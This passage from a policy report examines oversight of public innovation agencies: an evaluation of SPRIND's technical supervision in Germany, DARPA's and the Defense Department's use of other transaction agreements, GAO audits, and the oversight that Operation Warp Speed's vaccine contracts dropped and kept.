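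The evaluators found no added value in technical supervision and recommended abolishing it while keeping legal supervision. The board already examines whether SPRIND's decisions are lawful, sensible and economical, the government can intervene as owner, and the audit office can inspect the books. The evaluators could not identify any matter that only technical supervision covered. The people they interviewed also disagreed about its purpose. Some saw it as a safeguard against gross mismanagement, and others as a way to coordinate SPRIND's projects with the ministry's own programmes.

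The ministry unit responsible for SPRIND can use technical supervision alone, whereas it needs the agreement of colleagues or other ministries to act through the board or as owner. The evaluators saw this mainly as a risk, because a zealous official could demand to see every decision in advance and slow the agency down. SPRIND's managers shared this fear but described it as a possible problem, not a current one.

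The finance ministry saw the low threshold as an advantage. It called technical supervision "minimally invasive", a way to ask about SPRIND's internal organisation when board meetings had too little time for it. The economics ministry thought technical supervision helped prevent favouritism and saw no need for change. The research ministry's own representatives considered it dispensable.

### How strong is the evidence?

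The legal texts support the finding that technical supervision overlaps with other powers. The evidence that SPRIND would behave just as well without this supervision is much weaker. SPRIND had held its official powers for less than two years, and nobody had yet needed to use a formal power of intervention, so the evaluators had no serious conflict to study and relied largely on people's predictions of what would change.

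Apart from the staff of the foreign agencies, everyone the evaluators interviewed either worked for SPRIND or helped to oversee it. They did not interview federal auditors or rejected applicants, and they could not speak to the research ministry's representative on the board because of the change of government in 2025. They were impressed by the one meeting they watched, where members asked detailed questions and pressed the managers about late accounts from subsidiaries, although the members knew that evaluators were in the room.

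They also treated similar powers differently. They argued that the owner's rights influence SPRIND even when unused, because the managers anticipate what the owner might do. Technical supervision could work the same way, but they gave this possibility little weight. They reported how damaging it would be for the owner to intervene openly. If intervening could set off resignations, the threat of it is not very credible in a small dispute, which is where the finance ministry wanted an easier tool.

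The Schalast lawyers were more favourable in 2024, calling limited technical supervision a useful compromise because checking whether SPRIND spends public money economically takes more staff and closer attention than an unpaid board can usually provide. Some of the 2025 findings support this. The members of the Bundestag on the board had little time to prepare, and meetings left limited room for compliance and internal management. To address this, the evaluators proposed subcommittees and extra staff for the members, and the board could have both alongside technical supervision.

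The comparison with Vinnova, Innosuisse and ARIA adds only a little. Governments steer these agencies mainly through goals and results, and politicians generally do not sit on their boards. The evaluators concluded that SPRIND would remain one of the more tightly controlled agencies even without technical supervision. But Vinnova and Innosuisse have much broader tasks than SPRIND, and ARIA had existed for less than three years. The evaluators also wrote that ARIA was exempt from some provisions of the British FOI Act, but the Act does not cover ARIA at all.

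The evaluators recommended that if the Bundestag kept technical supervision, the ministry should at least define it more clearly, for example by agreeing on targets with SPRIND for one or more years.

Members of the AfD, the largest opposition party, asked the government whether it would follow the main recommendation. The government answered on 17 June 2026 that the ministry and SPRIND were working on a paper about "principles of cooperation". It did not say whether it would abolish technical supervision, which would require the Bundestag to amend the Act. The paper is closer to the fallback recommendation than to the main one.

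### What the government told parliament in June 2026

The same answers show how much the Bundestag can learn about SPRIND by asking. The government attached both evaluations in full and unredacted; it had previously published a summary of the first. It also said that the ministry's technical supervision uses no performance indicators. SPRIND does report indicators to its board and its owner, including the number of proposals, the amount invested and the share of planned reviews completed.

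Most of these figures measure activity and are weak evidence of results. SPRIND's target is for 3% of proposals to have breakthrough potential, and in the first quarter of 2026 it put the share at 14.3%. Because SPRIND makes this judgement itself, an outsider cannot tell from the figure whether the proposals have improved or SPRIND has become less strict.

The government refused to give company and funding details that were not already public. The AfD had asked how much SPRIND had paid each company, when it had paid and what share it owned. The government replied that the constitution protects trade secrets, and that this protection outweighed the members' interest in the information. Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping their finances private, but the 2024 evaluators had said that outsiders should be able to understand when, why and with how much money SPRIND invests in a company,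 which requires some of these details.

In other cases, SPRIND did not have the information itself. Some of its older contracts did not require companies to report standard business figures regularly, especially after the funding ended, so SPRIND surveyed 235 project teams in December 2025. Of the 162 that replied, 81 had earned revenue, and together the teams reported about €71 million in revenue for 2025. They also reported attracting about €2.80 of private capital for every euro of public money. These figures are self-reported, and the teams that did not reply may have done worse.

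Contracts signed since the start of 2026 contain wider reporting duties, which continue after SPRIND's funding ends. The other duties depend on the type of funding. Challenge teams report their progress after each stage, and SPRIND can inspect their documents at any time during the contract. Grant recipients must account for their spending with receipts. Where SPRIND owns shares, it usually has a seat on one of the company's governing bodies and the same rights as the main private investor. The duties the government listed concern money, progress and commercial success, and none requires a team to report accidents or dangerous results.

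SPRIND stopped funding three projects because their teams had missed milestones and broken their contracts. All three continued without its money. The government knew of no case between 2020 and 2025 in which SPRIND had demanded money back or imposed a sanction.

### Where safety could come in

An annex to SPRIND's contract with the ministries sets out its nine selection criteria in full:

- disruptive potential
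- type of innovation
- economic impact
- economic risk
- social implications
- competition
- technical risk
- stage of development
- quality of the team

None of them mentions safety. "Technical risk" most naturally means the chance that the technology will not work, so only "social implications" could cover harm from technology that does work.

The ministry's technical supervision is also poorly suited to dealing with a project's hazards. Under federal guidance, one purpose of ordinary technical supervision is to reduce risks to the public good, but the Act directs supervision of SPRIND towards procedures and economical spending instead. The ministry could ask whether SPRIND has a procedure for spotting hazards, but it would normally have to let the agency judge a particular project.

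As SPRIND's owner, the government could still stop a dangerous project by instructing the agency's managers, and the board could refuse to approve a large one. But SPRIND's own rules do not normally require approval from outside the agency before it pays for a company project costing less than €10 million.

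## How does DARPA contract outside the usual rules?

DARPA can avoid most procurement rules by signing other transaction agreements, whose terms it negotiates with each company. It was the first defence agency with this power, which the whole Defense Department now uses.

### From NASA to the Defense Department

Congress created the arrangement for NASA in 1958, amid alarm over Sputnik. The law that established the agency let it sign contracts, leases, cooperative agreements "or other transactions as may be necessary", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* (2019). Congress did not define "other transactions", so the term came to mean agreements that are not one of the standard kinds.

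DARPA received the authority in November 1989 as a trial that was limited to advanced research and due to expire in September 1991. According to the notes to the U.S. Code, Congress then removed the expiry date and gave the Army, Navy and Air Force the same power. In 1993 it allowed DARPA to use the agreements for prototypes too. In 2015 it made the prototype authority permanent for the whole Defense Department and allowed companies that finished a prototype to move to production without a second competition.

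Congress also came to favor wider use of these agreements. In 1998 a conference report said they were only for "exceptional cases" in which a normal contract or grant would not work. By 2017 Congress was telling the Secretary of Defense to prefer them for science, technology and prototyping where appropriate. In 2021 it deleted a clause that had limited research agreements to projects for which a standard contract was "not feasible or appropriate".

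DARPA is no longer the main user of the Defense Department's prototype agreements. In fiscal year 2013, it signed six of the department's 12 new agreements. In fiscal year 2017, it signed 23 of 94, while the Army signed 66, many of them on behalf of other parts of the department.

### Research agreements

A research agreement can cover anything from basic to advanced research. The statute sets two conditions, and both leave room for judgement. The work should not duplicate existing defence research, and the government should pay no more than half the cost if officials consider that practicable. This section of the statute does not require a competition.

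DARPA and the company negotiate the remaining terms, including who owns the results. The agency can pay in advance, and it can require the company to pay money back into an account for further research. Congress wanted DARPA to share in the proceeds if a technology with military uses also sold commercially.

### Prototype agreements

Officials must first decide whether a project counts as a prototype. The definition is broad and includes proofs of concept, new military uses of commercial technology and some kinds of software development.

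The project must then meet one of four conditions:

- A "nontraditional" defence contractor or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part.
- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- A senior procurement official explains in writing why exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

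A nontraditional contractor is a firm that has not, in the past year, done defence work subject to the government's full cost accounting standards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, classes companies as large as Microsoft and AstraZeneca as nontraditional. An established weapons maker can avoid paying a third of a project's cost by giving a nontraditional partner a significant role.

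The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* requires DARPA's director to approve any agreement expected to cost more than $100 million and to state in writing that using one is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, the director must find that using one is essential to critical national security objectives and tell the congressional defence committees at least 30 days in advance. Until December 2024, an under secretary outside DARPA, rather than the director, had to approve these largest agreements.

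Officials must hold a competition "to the maximum extent practicable", but they can design it themselves. They can listen to oral pitches, show companies a draft agreement and rewrite it with them. The ordinary rules restrict such conversations during competitive contracting. The Congressional Research Service found that about 89% of new prototype agreements between fiscal years 2013 and 2017 involved some form of competition.

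### Follow-on production agreements

If officials chose a company competitively and it successfully completes its prototype, the department can pay it to produce the technology without seeking other bids. The department decides whether the prototype succeeded. It can award the production deal even if its original call for proposals did not mention production, using either an ordinary contract or another "other transaction" agreement. For production deals above $100 million, a senior official must find the agreement essential to national security objectives and inform Congress at the time.

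One competition for a fairly small prototype can therefore lead to a much larger deal. The Army awarded Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets. The headsets had hardware and software problems, and the Army later reduced the programme. The Army had committed about $1.4 billion by April 2025 and planned to hold a new competition for the next version.

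DARPA mostly develops technology for the armed services to adopt, so production agreements matter more to them than to DARPA.

### Which rules fall away

| Ordinary rule | What it requires | Under an other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Competition in Contracting Act | Full and open competition, with listed exceptions | Competition for prototypes where practicable |
| Truth in Negotiations Act | Certified cost or pricing data for many large contracts | The parties negotiate what cost data the government sees |
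| Cost Accounting Standards | A uniform way to calculate and allocate costs | The company can usually keep its commercial accounting system |
| Standard termination clauses | The government can end the contract alone, but the company generally cannot | Some agreements also let the company withdraw |
| Bayh-Dole Act | The government keeps certain rights in inventions it helped pay for | The parties negotiate patent rights |
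| Contract Disputes Act | A set procedure for disputes | The agreement sets its own procedure |

Some purchasing policies, including parts of the rules that favour American-made goods, also do not apply.

Critics worry most about the loss of cost data. In *Other Transactions*, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, compares the agreements to buying a car without being able to ask for the sticker price. The group argues that most of the money, especially for research, reimburses companies for their costs, so the government depends on what they claim to have spent.

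Companies reply that the accounting rules keep them out of defence work. One industry representative told the Congressional Research Service that a compliant accounting system can cost millions of dollars, which large contractors can afford but start-ups often cannot. Several nontraditional companies also said the agreements made them more likely to work with the department.

### Protests by losing bidders

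A company that loses a bid for an ordinary federal contract can protest to GAO, which must rule within 100 days. GAO does not normally hear complaints about who won an other transaction agreement, but it will consider whether the agency should have used one. In 2024 it also accepted jurisdiction over some multi-phase awards in which an early phase narrowed the competitors for a later contract, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

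The other route is the US Court of Federal Claims, which hears disputes over federal contracts. In February 2025 it ruled in *Raytheon v. United States* that it could hear at least some protests over defence agreements, according to the law firm Pillsbury. So losing bidders have a remedy, but its limits are unsettled.

Officials value having few bid protests. A senior Air Force official complained of spending "a couple of years" on a protest, but the Congressional Research Service found that GAO settled 70% of its cases in less than 60 days.

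### What still binds DARPA

DARPA remains subject to freedom of information (FOI) law, which covers its agreements and its reports on projects. For five years, however, it does not have to disclose what companies submit when seeking a research award, including their proposals, confidential business plans and technical information. After that, the ordinary FOI exemptions still protect trade secrets. This exemption is much narrower than ARIA's.

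Congress can refuse to fund a particular programme, and federal law bars officials from committing money that Congress has not provided, whichever kind of agreement they use. The ethics rules for federal procurement also apply to prototype agreements.

Prototype agreements worth more than $5 million must normally let GAO examine every participant's records for up to three years after the final payment. But a company is exempt if it had no other agreement with a government audit clause in the previous year. GAO therefore has the weakest audit rights over newcomers, the firms that the agreements are meant to attract. The official in charge of contracting can also waive the requirement after explaining why to Congress and GAO.

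The department's inspector general can audit or investigate any DARPA programme. One review of 209 prototype agreements from fiscal years 1994 to 2001 found that traditional defence contractors had received 95% of the $5.7 billion. However, the president can remove inspectors general, and Donald Trump dismissed the department's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

Rules on the research itself also still apply. The federal policy on human subjects, known as the Common Rule, covers research that the government supports through a grant, contract or other agreement. It generally requires approval from an ethics board and participants' informed consent. A separate statute bars the Defense Department from paying for experiments on people without their consent, with limited exceptions.

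For autonomous weapons, the main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review certain weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Early research at DARPA will often come before the first review. The directive is department policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress.

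### Total Information Awareness

Total Information Awareness tested several of these checks. In early 2002 DARPA set up an office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to Ronald Reagan. An appeals court had overturned his convictions over the Iran-Contra affair. The office was to develop software to search government and commercial records for patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot.

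DARPA described the programme openly on its website, and Poindexter spoke about it at a DARPA conference in August 2002. Few outsiders paid attention until November, when newspapers explained that the software might search Americans' purchases, travel and medical records. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, requested documents under freedom of information law and won a court ruling in January 2003 over the fees the department wanted to charge.

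In February of that year, Congress threatened to cut off funding unless the administration reported on the programme's costs, purpose and effects on privacy. It also barred the government from using the system against Americans without specific legal authority. DARPA delivered the report in May and renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness.

In July two senators publicised a related DARPA project, a market in which traders could bet on political events in the Middle East, potentially including attacks. The department cancelled it almost immediately, and Poindexter left in August. The defence spending act that became law at the end of September ended funding for the programme and closed his office, though a few of its other projects survived.

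Outside scrutiny stopped the programme less than a year after the newspaper reports, without anyone having to prove that DARPA had broken the law. The inspector general's report came out in December 2003, after Congress had cut the money, and criticised DARPA for not formally assessing the effects on privacy.

FOI law played only a supporting role because journalists started with what DARPA had already published. This kind of scrutiny depends on an agency describing its work openly and on the subject being alarming enough to make the news, so a dangerous project that sounded dull might have received less attention.

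Public pressure ended the visible programme, but the 2003 act let intelligence agencies keep developing some of the tools for use against foreign targets, under a classified part of the budget. *National Journal* reported in 2006 that parts of the programme had continued under new names, through a research office linked to the National Security Agency. Outsiders could see less of this work than before.

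Parliament would find it harder to do the same to an ARIA programme, because MPs do not vote on the agency's individual projects.

### What GAO found across the government

GAO's *Federal Acquisitions* (2016) examined the 11 federal agencies that then had authority to use "other transaction" agreements, drawing on data from fiscal years 2010 to 2014. Nine used the agreements for research, development and demonstration. Officials at seven said they could negotiate around terms that put companies off, such as those on intellectual property and cost accounting.

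Most agencies had 75 agreements or fewer in 2010, and numbers generally stayed low. The large users were NASA, which grew from about 2,220 agreements to 3,220, and the Transportation Security Administration, which grew from about 400 to 640. Both used them for tasks other than research, including airport security and public education. The study has little information on the Defense Department's use of the agreements since the period it covers.

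### What GAO found at the Defense Department

GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that the Defense Department committed $1.8 billion through prototype and production agreements in fiscal year 2016 and more than $18 billion in 2024. Most of the increase had come by 2021, when the total was nearly $17 billion, including $3.4 billion from the Army for a covid-19 vaccine. The total fell to about $12 billion in 2022 before rising again.

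Prototypes accounted for $56.3 billion of the $62.9 billion committed from 2021 to 2024. These totals understate what the department spends outside the ordinary rules because they exclude research agreements, the first kind DARPA was allowed to use.

Half of the prototype money went to consortia, which are groups of companies and universities that work on a particular technology. Four of the ten largest recipients were consortium managers. Advanced Technology International, the consortium manager in Operation Warp Speed, received $15.5 billion and passed most of it on to members.

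GAO found that the department could not tell whether the agreements were working, because it did not reliably track which prototypes led to ordinary production contracts. The department's report to Congress for 2023 listed 48 such contracts, but only seven were ordinary production contracts. Most of the others were additional prototype or production agreements.

The department's records also did not always show which company did the work. GAO checked 2,431 records of consortium projects from 2023 and 2024 and found that 395 named the consortium's manager instead of the member company. Contracting officials had the right names in their own files, but that information was hard for Congress to use.

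Similar gaps made it impossible to measure how much money reached new suppliers. About 94% of the money went to agreements in which a nontraditional firm took part "to a significant extent", but the central data do not show whether that firm was the main contractor or a subcontractor making one component.

GAO also examined 18 weapons projects that had started with prototype agreements, 12 from the Army and six from the space programmes:

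| Route to production | Projects |
|---|---|
| Move to an ordinary contract after further development | 10 |
| Follow-on production without a new competition | 2 |
| Deliver through prototype agreements alone | 2 |
| Not yet decided | 4 |

Officials liked the freedom to negotiate during the prototype stage. For production, they often wanted the protections they had given up, above all clear information about costs and the right to end the agreement. One official who had signed a production agreement thought an ordinary contract would have given the government a better price. An office had also turned down requests for production agreements because it had too few experienced staff to write them.

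The 18 projects are not a representative sample, and none was a DARPA programme. They also do not show that the agreements cause failure. The Army cancelled one, a long-range howitzer, because its gun could not withstand repeated firing, a problem GAO blamed on immature technology.

GAO recommended that the department track the ordinary production contracts that follow prototypes and report fully on who does consortium work. The department accepted both recommendations. Congress had already ordered the department in December 2024 to set up, within a year, a process for tracking awards to small and nontraditional companies.

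According to GAO's *Acquisition Reform*, the Defense Department praised its early prototype agreements in a 1999 report to Congress but offered only limited data on their usefulness. DARPA has also had gaps in its own checks. In 2019, GAO reported that DARPA planned to check its files to see whether its awards had followed its own review policy.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 defence act

The Trump administration decided to expand use of the agreements before the department had fixed its data. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense told officials to use them by default for software bought through the department's fast-track process. On 9 April Trump signed Executive Order 14265, which gave first preference to commercial products and a general preference to other transaction agreements. A November memorandum said the department would soon require these and other routes outside the Federal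 Acquisition Regulation "whenever feasible", according to *The Rise of OTA in Defense Contracting*, a guide by the law firm PilieroMazza.

These instructions had little immediate effect. GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025), a market analysis from 1 December, found no real increase in spending or use. The analysis appeared less than eight months after the order and only weeks after the November memorandum, so it is weak evidence about the longer term.

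Congress passed the defence act for fiscal 2026 in December 2025 and wrote much of the executive order into it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The act still uses the department's old name (American Bar Association, 2026).

The act's only change to the main statute on prototype agreements was to correct the spelling of "Undersecretary", according to the amendment notes in PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*. Congress had considered a larger change in the FoRGED Act, a bill that would have allowed production agreements for proven technology without a prototype first.

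The act instead widened a related route, the commercial solutions opening, in which the department publishes a general call and picks from the proposals it receives. A company that wins such a competition can now move to production without competing again for any commercial product or service, not only innovative ones, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Officials must still justify the decision. The awards can be other transaction agreements, according to Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026).

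GovWin's *Acquisition Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* says the act also expanded other transaction authority by loosening the rules on experimental purchases. The Congressional Research Service generally treats the power to make such purchases as separate from other transaction authority.

Other sections made ordinary contracts more like other transaction agreements. Nontraditional contractors no longer have to supply certified cost data or follow the standard rules that determine which costs the government will pay, according to JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA*. For other companies, the act raised the threshold for requiring certified cost data to $10 million. It also raised an approval threshold for noncompetitive awards from $10 million to $100 million.

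The act also discourages some protests. Taft's *FY26 NDAA* explains that when a company's protest delays the replacement of a contract it already holds, the department will be able to withhold up to 5% of what the company earns from the delay. The company loses that money if GAO finds that the protest had no reasonable basis.

DARPA can therefore give up some cost checks on a start-up even when it signs an ordinary contract. The type of agreement now matters less for cost data than it did in 2024, though it still affects competition, patents and bid protests.

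### The case for wider use

The existing statutes require research or a prototype, so the department cannot easily use an agreement to buy a commercial product that needs no development. In *Expanding Other Transaction Authority*, Kwastel and Murphy (2026) proposed that Congress add a section of law to allow such purchases. They work at MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the US government.

Kwastel and Murphy's version would drop the four conditions for prototypes. Officials would hold a competition where practicable or rely on a "recent and relevant" earlier one, and the department would define those words in its own guidance. Kwastel and Murphy note that NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and several other bodies already have authority without a research or prototype requirement.

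They also wanted the department to repeal its own regulations on prototype agreements, which still limit them to projects relevant to weapons. In *Telesto Group v. United States*, a dispute over an Army business system, the Court of Federal Claims suggested in a footnote that a bidder might have overturned the award had it raised that limit. The argument for repeal is persuasive on its own terms, because a regulation narrower than the statute invites lawsuits over agreements that Congress has allowed.

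The case for the new section is weaker. Officials told GAO that existing commercial products are less risky and better suited to production agreements than complex new weapons. But the ordinary rules already include simplified procedures for buying commercial goods. Kwastel and Murphy left the comparison with those procedures to another paper, so it is unclear what the government would gain by giving up the remaining protections. Since the 2026 act, nontraditional firms have also been exempt from much of the cost paperwork that once justified a separate kind of agreement.

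The new section would also remove the condition that links the agreements to new suppliers, so a large weapons maker could use an agreement for a commercial product without finding a nontraditional partner or paying a third of the cost. GAO's findings suggest that the department would have trouble telling Congress whether the change had brought in new companies or mainly helped existing ones.

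## What oversight did Operation Warp Speed drop, and what did it keep?

Operation Warp Speed relied heavily on other transaction agreements, which fall outside the usual procurement rules. Officials told Congress about the biggest ones only after signing and kept the terms from the public for months. They left the main safety checks in place, so companies still had to run clinical trials and convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that their vaccines worked.

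### How the programme bought vaccines

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) led vaccine development, while the Defense Department helped coordinate supply, production and distribution. From more than 100 candidates, officials eventually backed six vaccines based on three different technologies, so that the programme could still succeed if one technology failed. They looked for vaccines with strong early data that could enter large trials by November 2020 and be made in very large quantities by mid-2021.

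The government also paid for factories and mass production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine failed, taxpayers would lose the money, but nobody would receive an untested product. HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* said this raised "the financial risk, but not the product risk".

HHS needed the Defense Department partly for its legal powers. The HHS office that bought vaccines could use other transaction agreements only for advanced research and development, not for prototypes or production. HHS also had too few contracting staff for the emergency.

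By March 2021 the defence, health and homeland security departments had committed at least $12.5 billion to the pandemic response through these agreements, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021). That was 23% of their contract and agreement commitments to the response, compared with 2% of the three departments' total in fiscal year 2019. Of the $12.5 billion, $8.9 billion went to vaccines, through seven agreements with five companies. The sixth vaccine company, Moderna, had ordinary contracts.

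| Company | Route | Committed by March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | Army agreement through Advanced Technology International (ATI) | $2.03 billion |
| Sanofi | Army agreement through ATI | $1.8 billion |
| Novavax | Army agreement through ATI | $1.6 billion |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | HHS agreement for development; Army agreement through ATI for manufacturing | $1.1 billion; $1.0 billion |
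| AstraZeneca | HHS agreement, then a direct Army agreement | $0.13 billion; $1.2 billion |
| Moderna | Ordinary procurement contracts | $5.3 billion |

The Army signed its vaccine agreements under its authority to pay for prototypes, and Pfizer's "prototype" included delivering 100 million doses. When officials wanted more in December 2020, Pfizer had not finished delivering the first 100 million, so the Army could not yet move to a production agreement without a new competition. It instead bought the next 200 million doses through ordinary contracts worth $4 billion.

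### The consortium route

The Army used an existing agreement for most of these companies. In 2016 it had signed a 20-year agreement, worth up to an estimated $10 billion, with a consortium that worked on medical defences against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. ATI managed the consortium. In 2020 officials added covid-19 projects and more money to the agreement, and Pfizer and Novavax joined the consortium.

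Robert Tuohy, ATI's former chief operating officer, explained the process in NPR's investigation *How Operation Warp Speed's big vaccine contracts could stay secret*. ATI sent the government's request for proposals to the members, checked that their replies were complete and passed them on to government officials, who chose the companies. ATI then signed an agreement with each winner and passed on the money. Tuohy said nobody had explicitly told ATI that it was helping Operation Warp Speed.

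The arrangement was quick and cheap. The Army's five awards through this consortium, four for vaccines and one for an antibody treatment, took 45 days on average. ATI waived its fixed fee on covid-19 work and received about 0.12% of the money as payment for its services.

GAO was more concerned about how close ATI came to decisions that only officials should make. Federal guidance allows contractors to support such decisions but requires agencies to assess the risk of contractor influence and to plan extra supervision. GAO examined six agreements the Defense Department awarded through ATI and found no such assessment in any of the files.

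In one of the six, for wearable devices to detect covid-19, ATI analysed the companies' proposed costs, and an Army official reviewed that analysis before deciding that the prices were fair. The official said he made sure everyone "stayed in their lanes", but acknowledged that his office had limited contracting capacity. An overstretched office is more likely to accept an intermediary's analysis without checking it closely. GAO did not accuse ATI of influencing any award.

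Lawyers at Knowledge Ecology International, a nonprofit that works on intellectual property, questioned whether Operation Warp Speed should have used this consortium at all. The Army had set it up to make military personnel more effective, but the program was buying vaccines for the whole country. Tuohy replied that the consortium's mission was flexible.

### Approval and notice to Congress

Congress relaxed some of the checks on large agreements. The CARES Act, the March 2020 relief law, let the under secretaries of defense delegate their approval of prototype agreements above $500 million. It also let the Defense Department notify Congress of these agreements afterwards instead of 30 days in advance. HHS could also sign agreements above $100 million without the usual written approval from its finance chief.

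The Army used both freedoms for all five of its vaccine agreements. Its own senior procurement official approved them, and the department told the committees within a week after each award, so Congress lost the chance to object before the agreements bound the government.

Officials also let some companies start work before the terms were final. The Army's agreements with Sanofi, Novavax and AstraZeneca at first left open terms such as the total cost and parts of the clinical trials. Officials settled these in December 2020, two to five months later. HHS's first agreement with AstraZeneca did not settle which intellectual property rights the government would receive. A company that has already started work on an urgent vaccine is in a strong position to negotiate the remaining terms.

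### How the contracts became public

In 2020 NPR filed a freedom of information (FOI) request with HHS for the department's $1.6 billion contract with Novavax. HHS replied that it had "no records", because the agreement was between Novavax and ATI, a private firm. NPR reported on 29 September that more than $6 billion had gone through ATI. It was unclear whether FOI law covered agreements held by private firms.

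Members of Congress had not known either. NPR's *Call For Administration's COVID-19 Vaccine Contracts To Be Disclosed* reports that Democratic congressman Lloyd Doggett had been working on a bill to create a public database of covid-19 spending and said he would rewrite it to cover such intermediaries. HHS said it was committed to "maximum transparency" but could not release confidential business information. Knowledge Ecology International and the consumer group Public Citizen both sued after their requests went unanswered.

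HHS began publishing vaccine contracts in late October. The first, with Moderna, was an ordinary contract. Only 14 of its 53 pages were free of redactions, according to NPR's *A Federal Coronavirus Vaccine Contract Released At Last, But Redactions Obscure Terms*. HHS had redacted the price as a trade secret, although it had announced in August that the deal was worth $1.5 billion. A week later, Moderna disclosed much of the hidden text in a financial filing for investors, and HHS replaced its version with a fuller one.

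The agreements made through ATI followed in November. Regeneron, which made the antibody treatment, published its agreement on 5 November. HHS released Johnson & Johnson's two days later, while the country awaited the presidential election result, according to NPR's *HHS Released More Coronavirus Vaccine Contracts As Election Results Unfolded*. Novavax then published a contract that the government had not yet released, and HHS released Pfizer's the following week.

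The disclosures suggest that the intermediary delayed public access but did not block it. HHS now has more than 100 Operation Warp Speed documents in its online FOI library, including the consortium agreement and contracts with all six vaccine companies. But the public could read the vaccine agreements only after the government had signed them. Ordinary contracts did not guarantee openness either, since Moderna's was redacted.

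### What the terms left out

Critics first looked for march-in rights. Under US patent law, these normally let the government license an invention to others if it funded the research behind the invention and the owner does not make it available on reasonable terms. Some lawyers think this covers excessive prices, but drug companies disagree.

NPR (2020) reported that Moderna's contract included the standard clause and that Novavax's appeared to contain something similar. Johnson & Johnson's agreement allowed the government to step in only under narrower conditions, which would no longer apply once covid-19 stopped being a public health emergency. It also excluded manufacturing know-how and clinical data from the information the government could claim. The government would therefore have struggled to bring in another manufacturer if supplies had run short.

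Of the agreements released by late November, Pfizer's $1.95 billion deal gave the government the fewest rights, experts said in NPR's *Pfizer's Coronavirus Vaccine Supply Contract Excludes Many Taxpayer Protections* (2020). The agreement ruled out march-in rights and left Pfizer with all the data. Robin Feldman, a law professor, accused the government of "giving away the store".

HHS replied that it had not paid for Pfizer's research and so had no claim to the results. The department would pay $19.50 a dose for 100 million doses, but only if the FDA authorised the vaccine, whereas the other companies' agreements did not depend on authorisation. Quartz's *What we don't know about Pfizer's Operation Warp Speed deal* reported that Pfizer also stressed it had taken no federal research money.

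HHS had a reasonable case on Pfizer, because the company bore the risk that its vaccine would fail. That defence does not work for Johnson & Johnson, because HHS had spent more than $1 billion helping to develop its vaccine. Still, the standard clause might have done little during the pandemic, because no federal agency had ever used march-in rights by then and the procedure can take a long time.

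### The chief adviser's investments

The administration used another private intermediary to hire Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief adviser. Slaoui had run the vaccines business at the drug company GSK and sat on Moderna's board. Federal employees must disclose their finances and sell investments that relate to their work. Slaoui refused those terms, so the administration treated him as a contractor, according to ProPublica's *Trump's Vaccine Czar Refuses to Give Up Stock in Drug Company*. He worked through the firm Advanced Decision Vectors, reportedly for $1.

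Slaoui left Moderna's board in May 2020 and agreed to sell stock worth about $12 million, but he kept his GSK shares. GSK and Sanofi were developing a vaccine together, and HHS announced about $2 billion for it in July. Public Citizen had complained to HHS's inspector general in May that Slaoui was doing an employee's job and should follow the ethics rules for employees. The inspector general ruled in July that he could keep his investments, Common Dreams (2020) reported.

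The dispute then moved to Congress. Slaoui said he only gave advice, but Senator Warren's office (2020) called this implausible for one of the two people in charge of the programme. Advanced Decision Vectors had also hired two former Pfizer executives as consultants, according to FDAnews' *Coronavirus Subcommittee Seeks Answers on Warp Speed Conflicts of Interests*. James Clyburn (2020), who chaired the House subcommittee on the pandemic, wrote to the firm in September and said that newly obtained documents suggested its advisers might have significant undisclosed conflicts of interest.

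Nobody showed that Slaoui had steered money to a company in which he held shares. By January 2021, the Sanofi and GSK vaccine was the only one of the six that had not entered the final phase of trials, but a biased decision could also have favoured a slow vaccine. The employee rules would have required him to sell the shares before the awards, which would have removed this reason to question his motives.

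### The liability shield

People harmed by a covid-19 vaccine generally cannot sue its manufacturer. The protection comes from the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, which lets the health secretary shield companies that make or distribute medical products for an emergency. Alex Azar, then health secretary, invoked it in March 2020, two months before Operation Warp Speed began. The main exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and those cases must go to a federal court in Washington.

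Injured people can instead apply to a government compensation programme, normally within a year of vaccination. It can pay medical costs and lost earnings but nothing for pain and suffering.

This shield covered Moderna under its ordinary contracts as fully as it covered Pfizer, so it did not come from the flexible agreements. American vaccine makers also have some protection in normal times, because people who believe a routine vaccine injured them must claim from a separate no-fault fund before they can sue. But the 2005 act goes further and largely removes the threat of lawsuits as a reason for companies to be careful. The public therefore relied more on clinical trials and the FDA's review for protection.

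### What GAO recommended, and what agencies did

GAO studied 15 agreements, seven for vaccines and eight for other products, which accounted for 81% of the money the departments had committed through pandemic agreements. GAO chose them mainly for their size, so they are a good guide to the largest agreements but not to all pandemic agreements.

Its main finding was that Congress and the public could not track the money in the federal procurement database. The database listed ATI as the recipient of $7.2 billion, although ATI had passed nearly all of it to five drug companies. Agencies had also mislabelled at least $1.6 billion, mostly HHS money that the department had recorded as ordinary contracts.

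GAO made 14 recommendations. The departments accepted 11, and the Department of Homeland Security rejected two. The Defense Department partly accepted the other, arguing that it was unlikely to use these agreements in future emergencies. GAO pointed out that spending through them had more than tripled between fiscal years 2017 and 2019, before the pandemic.

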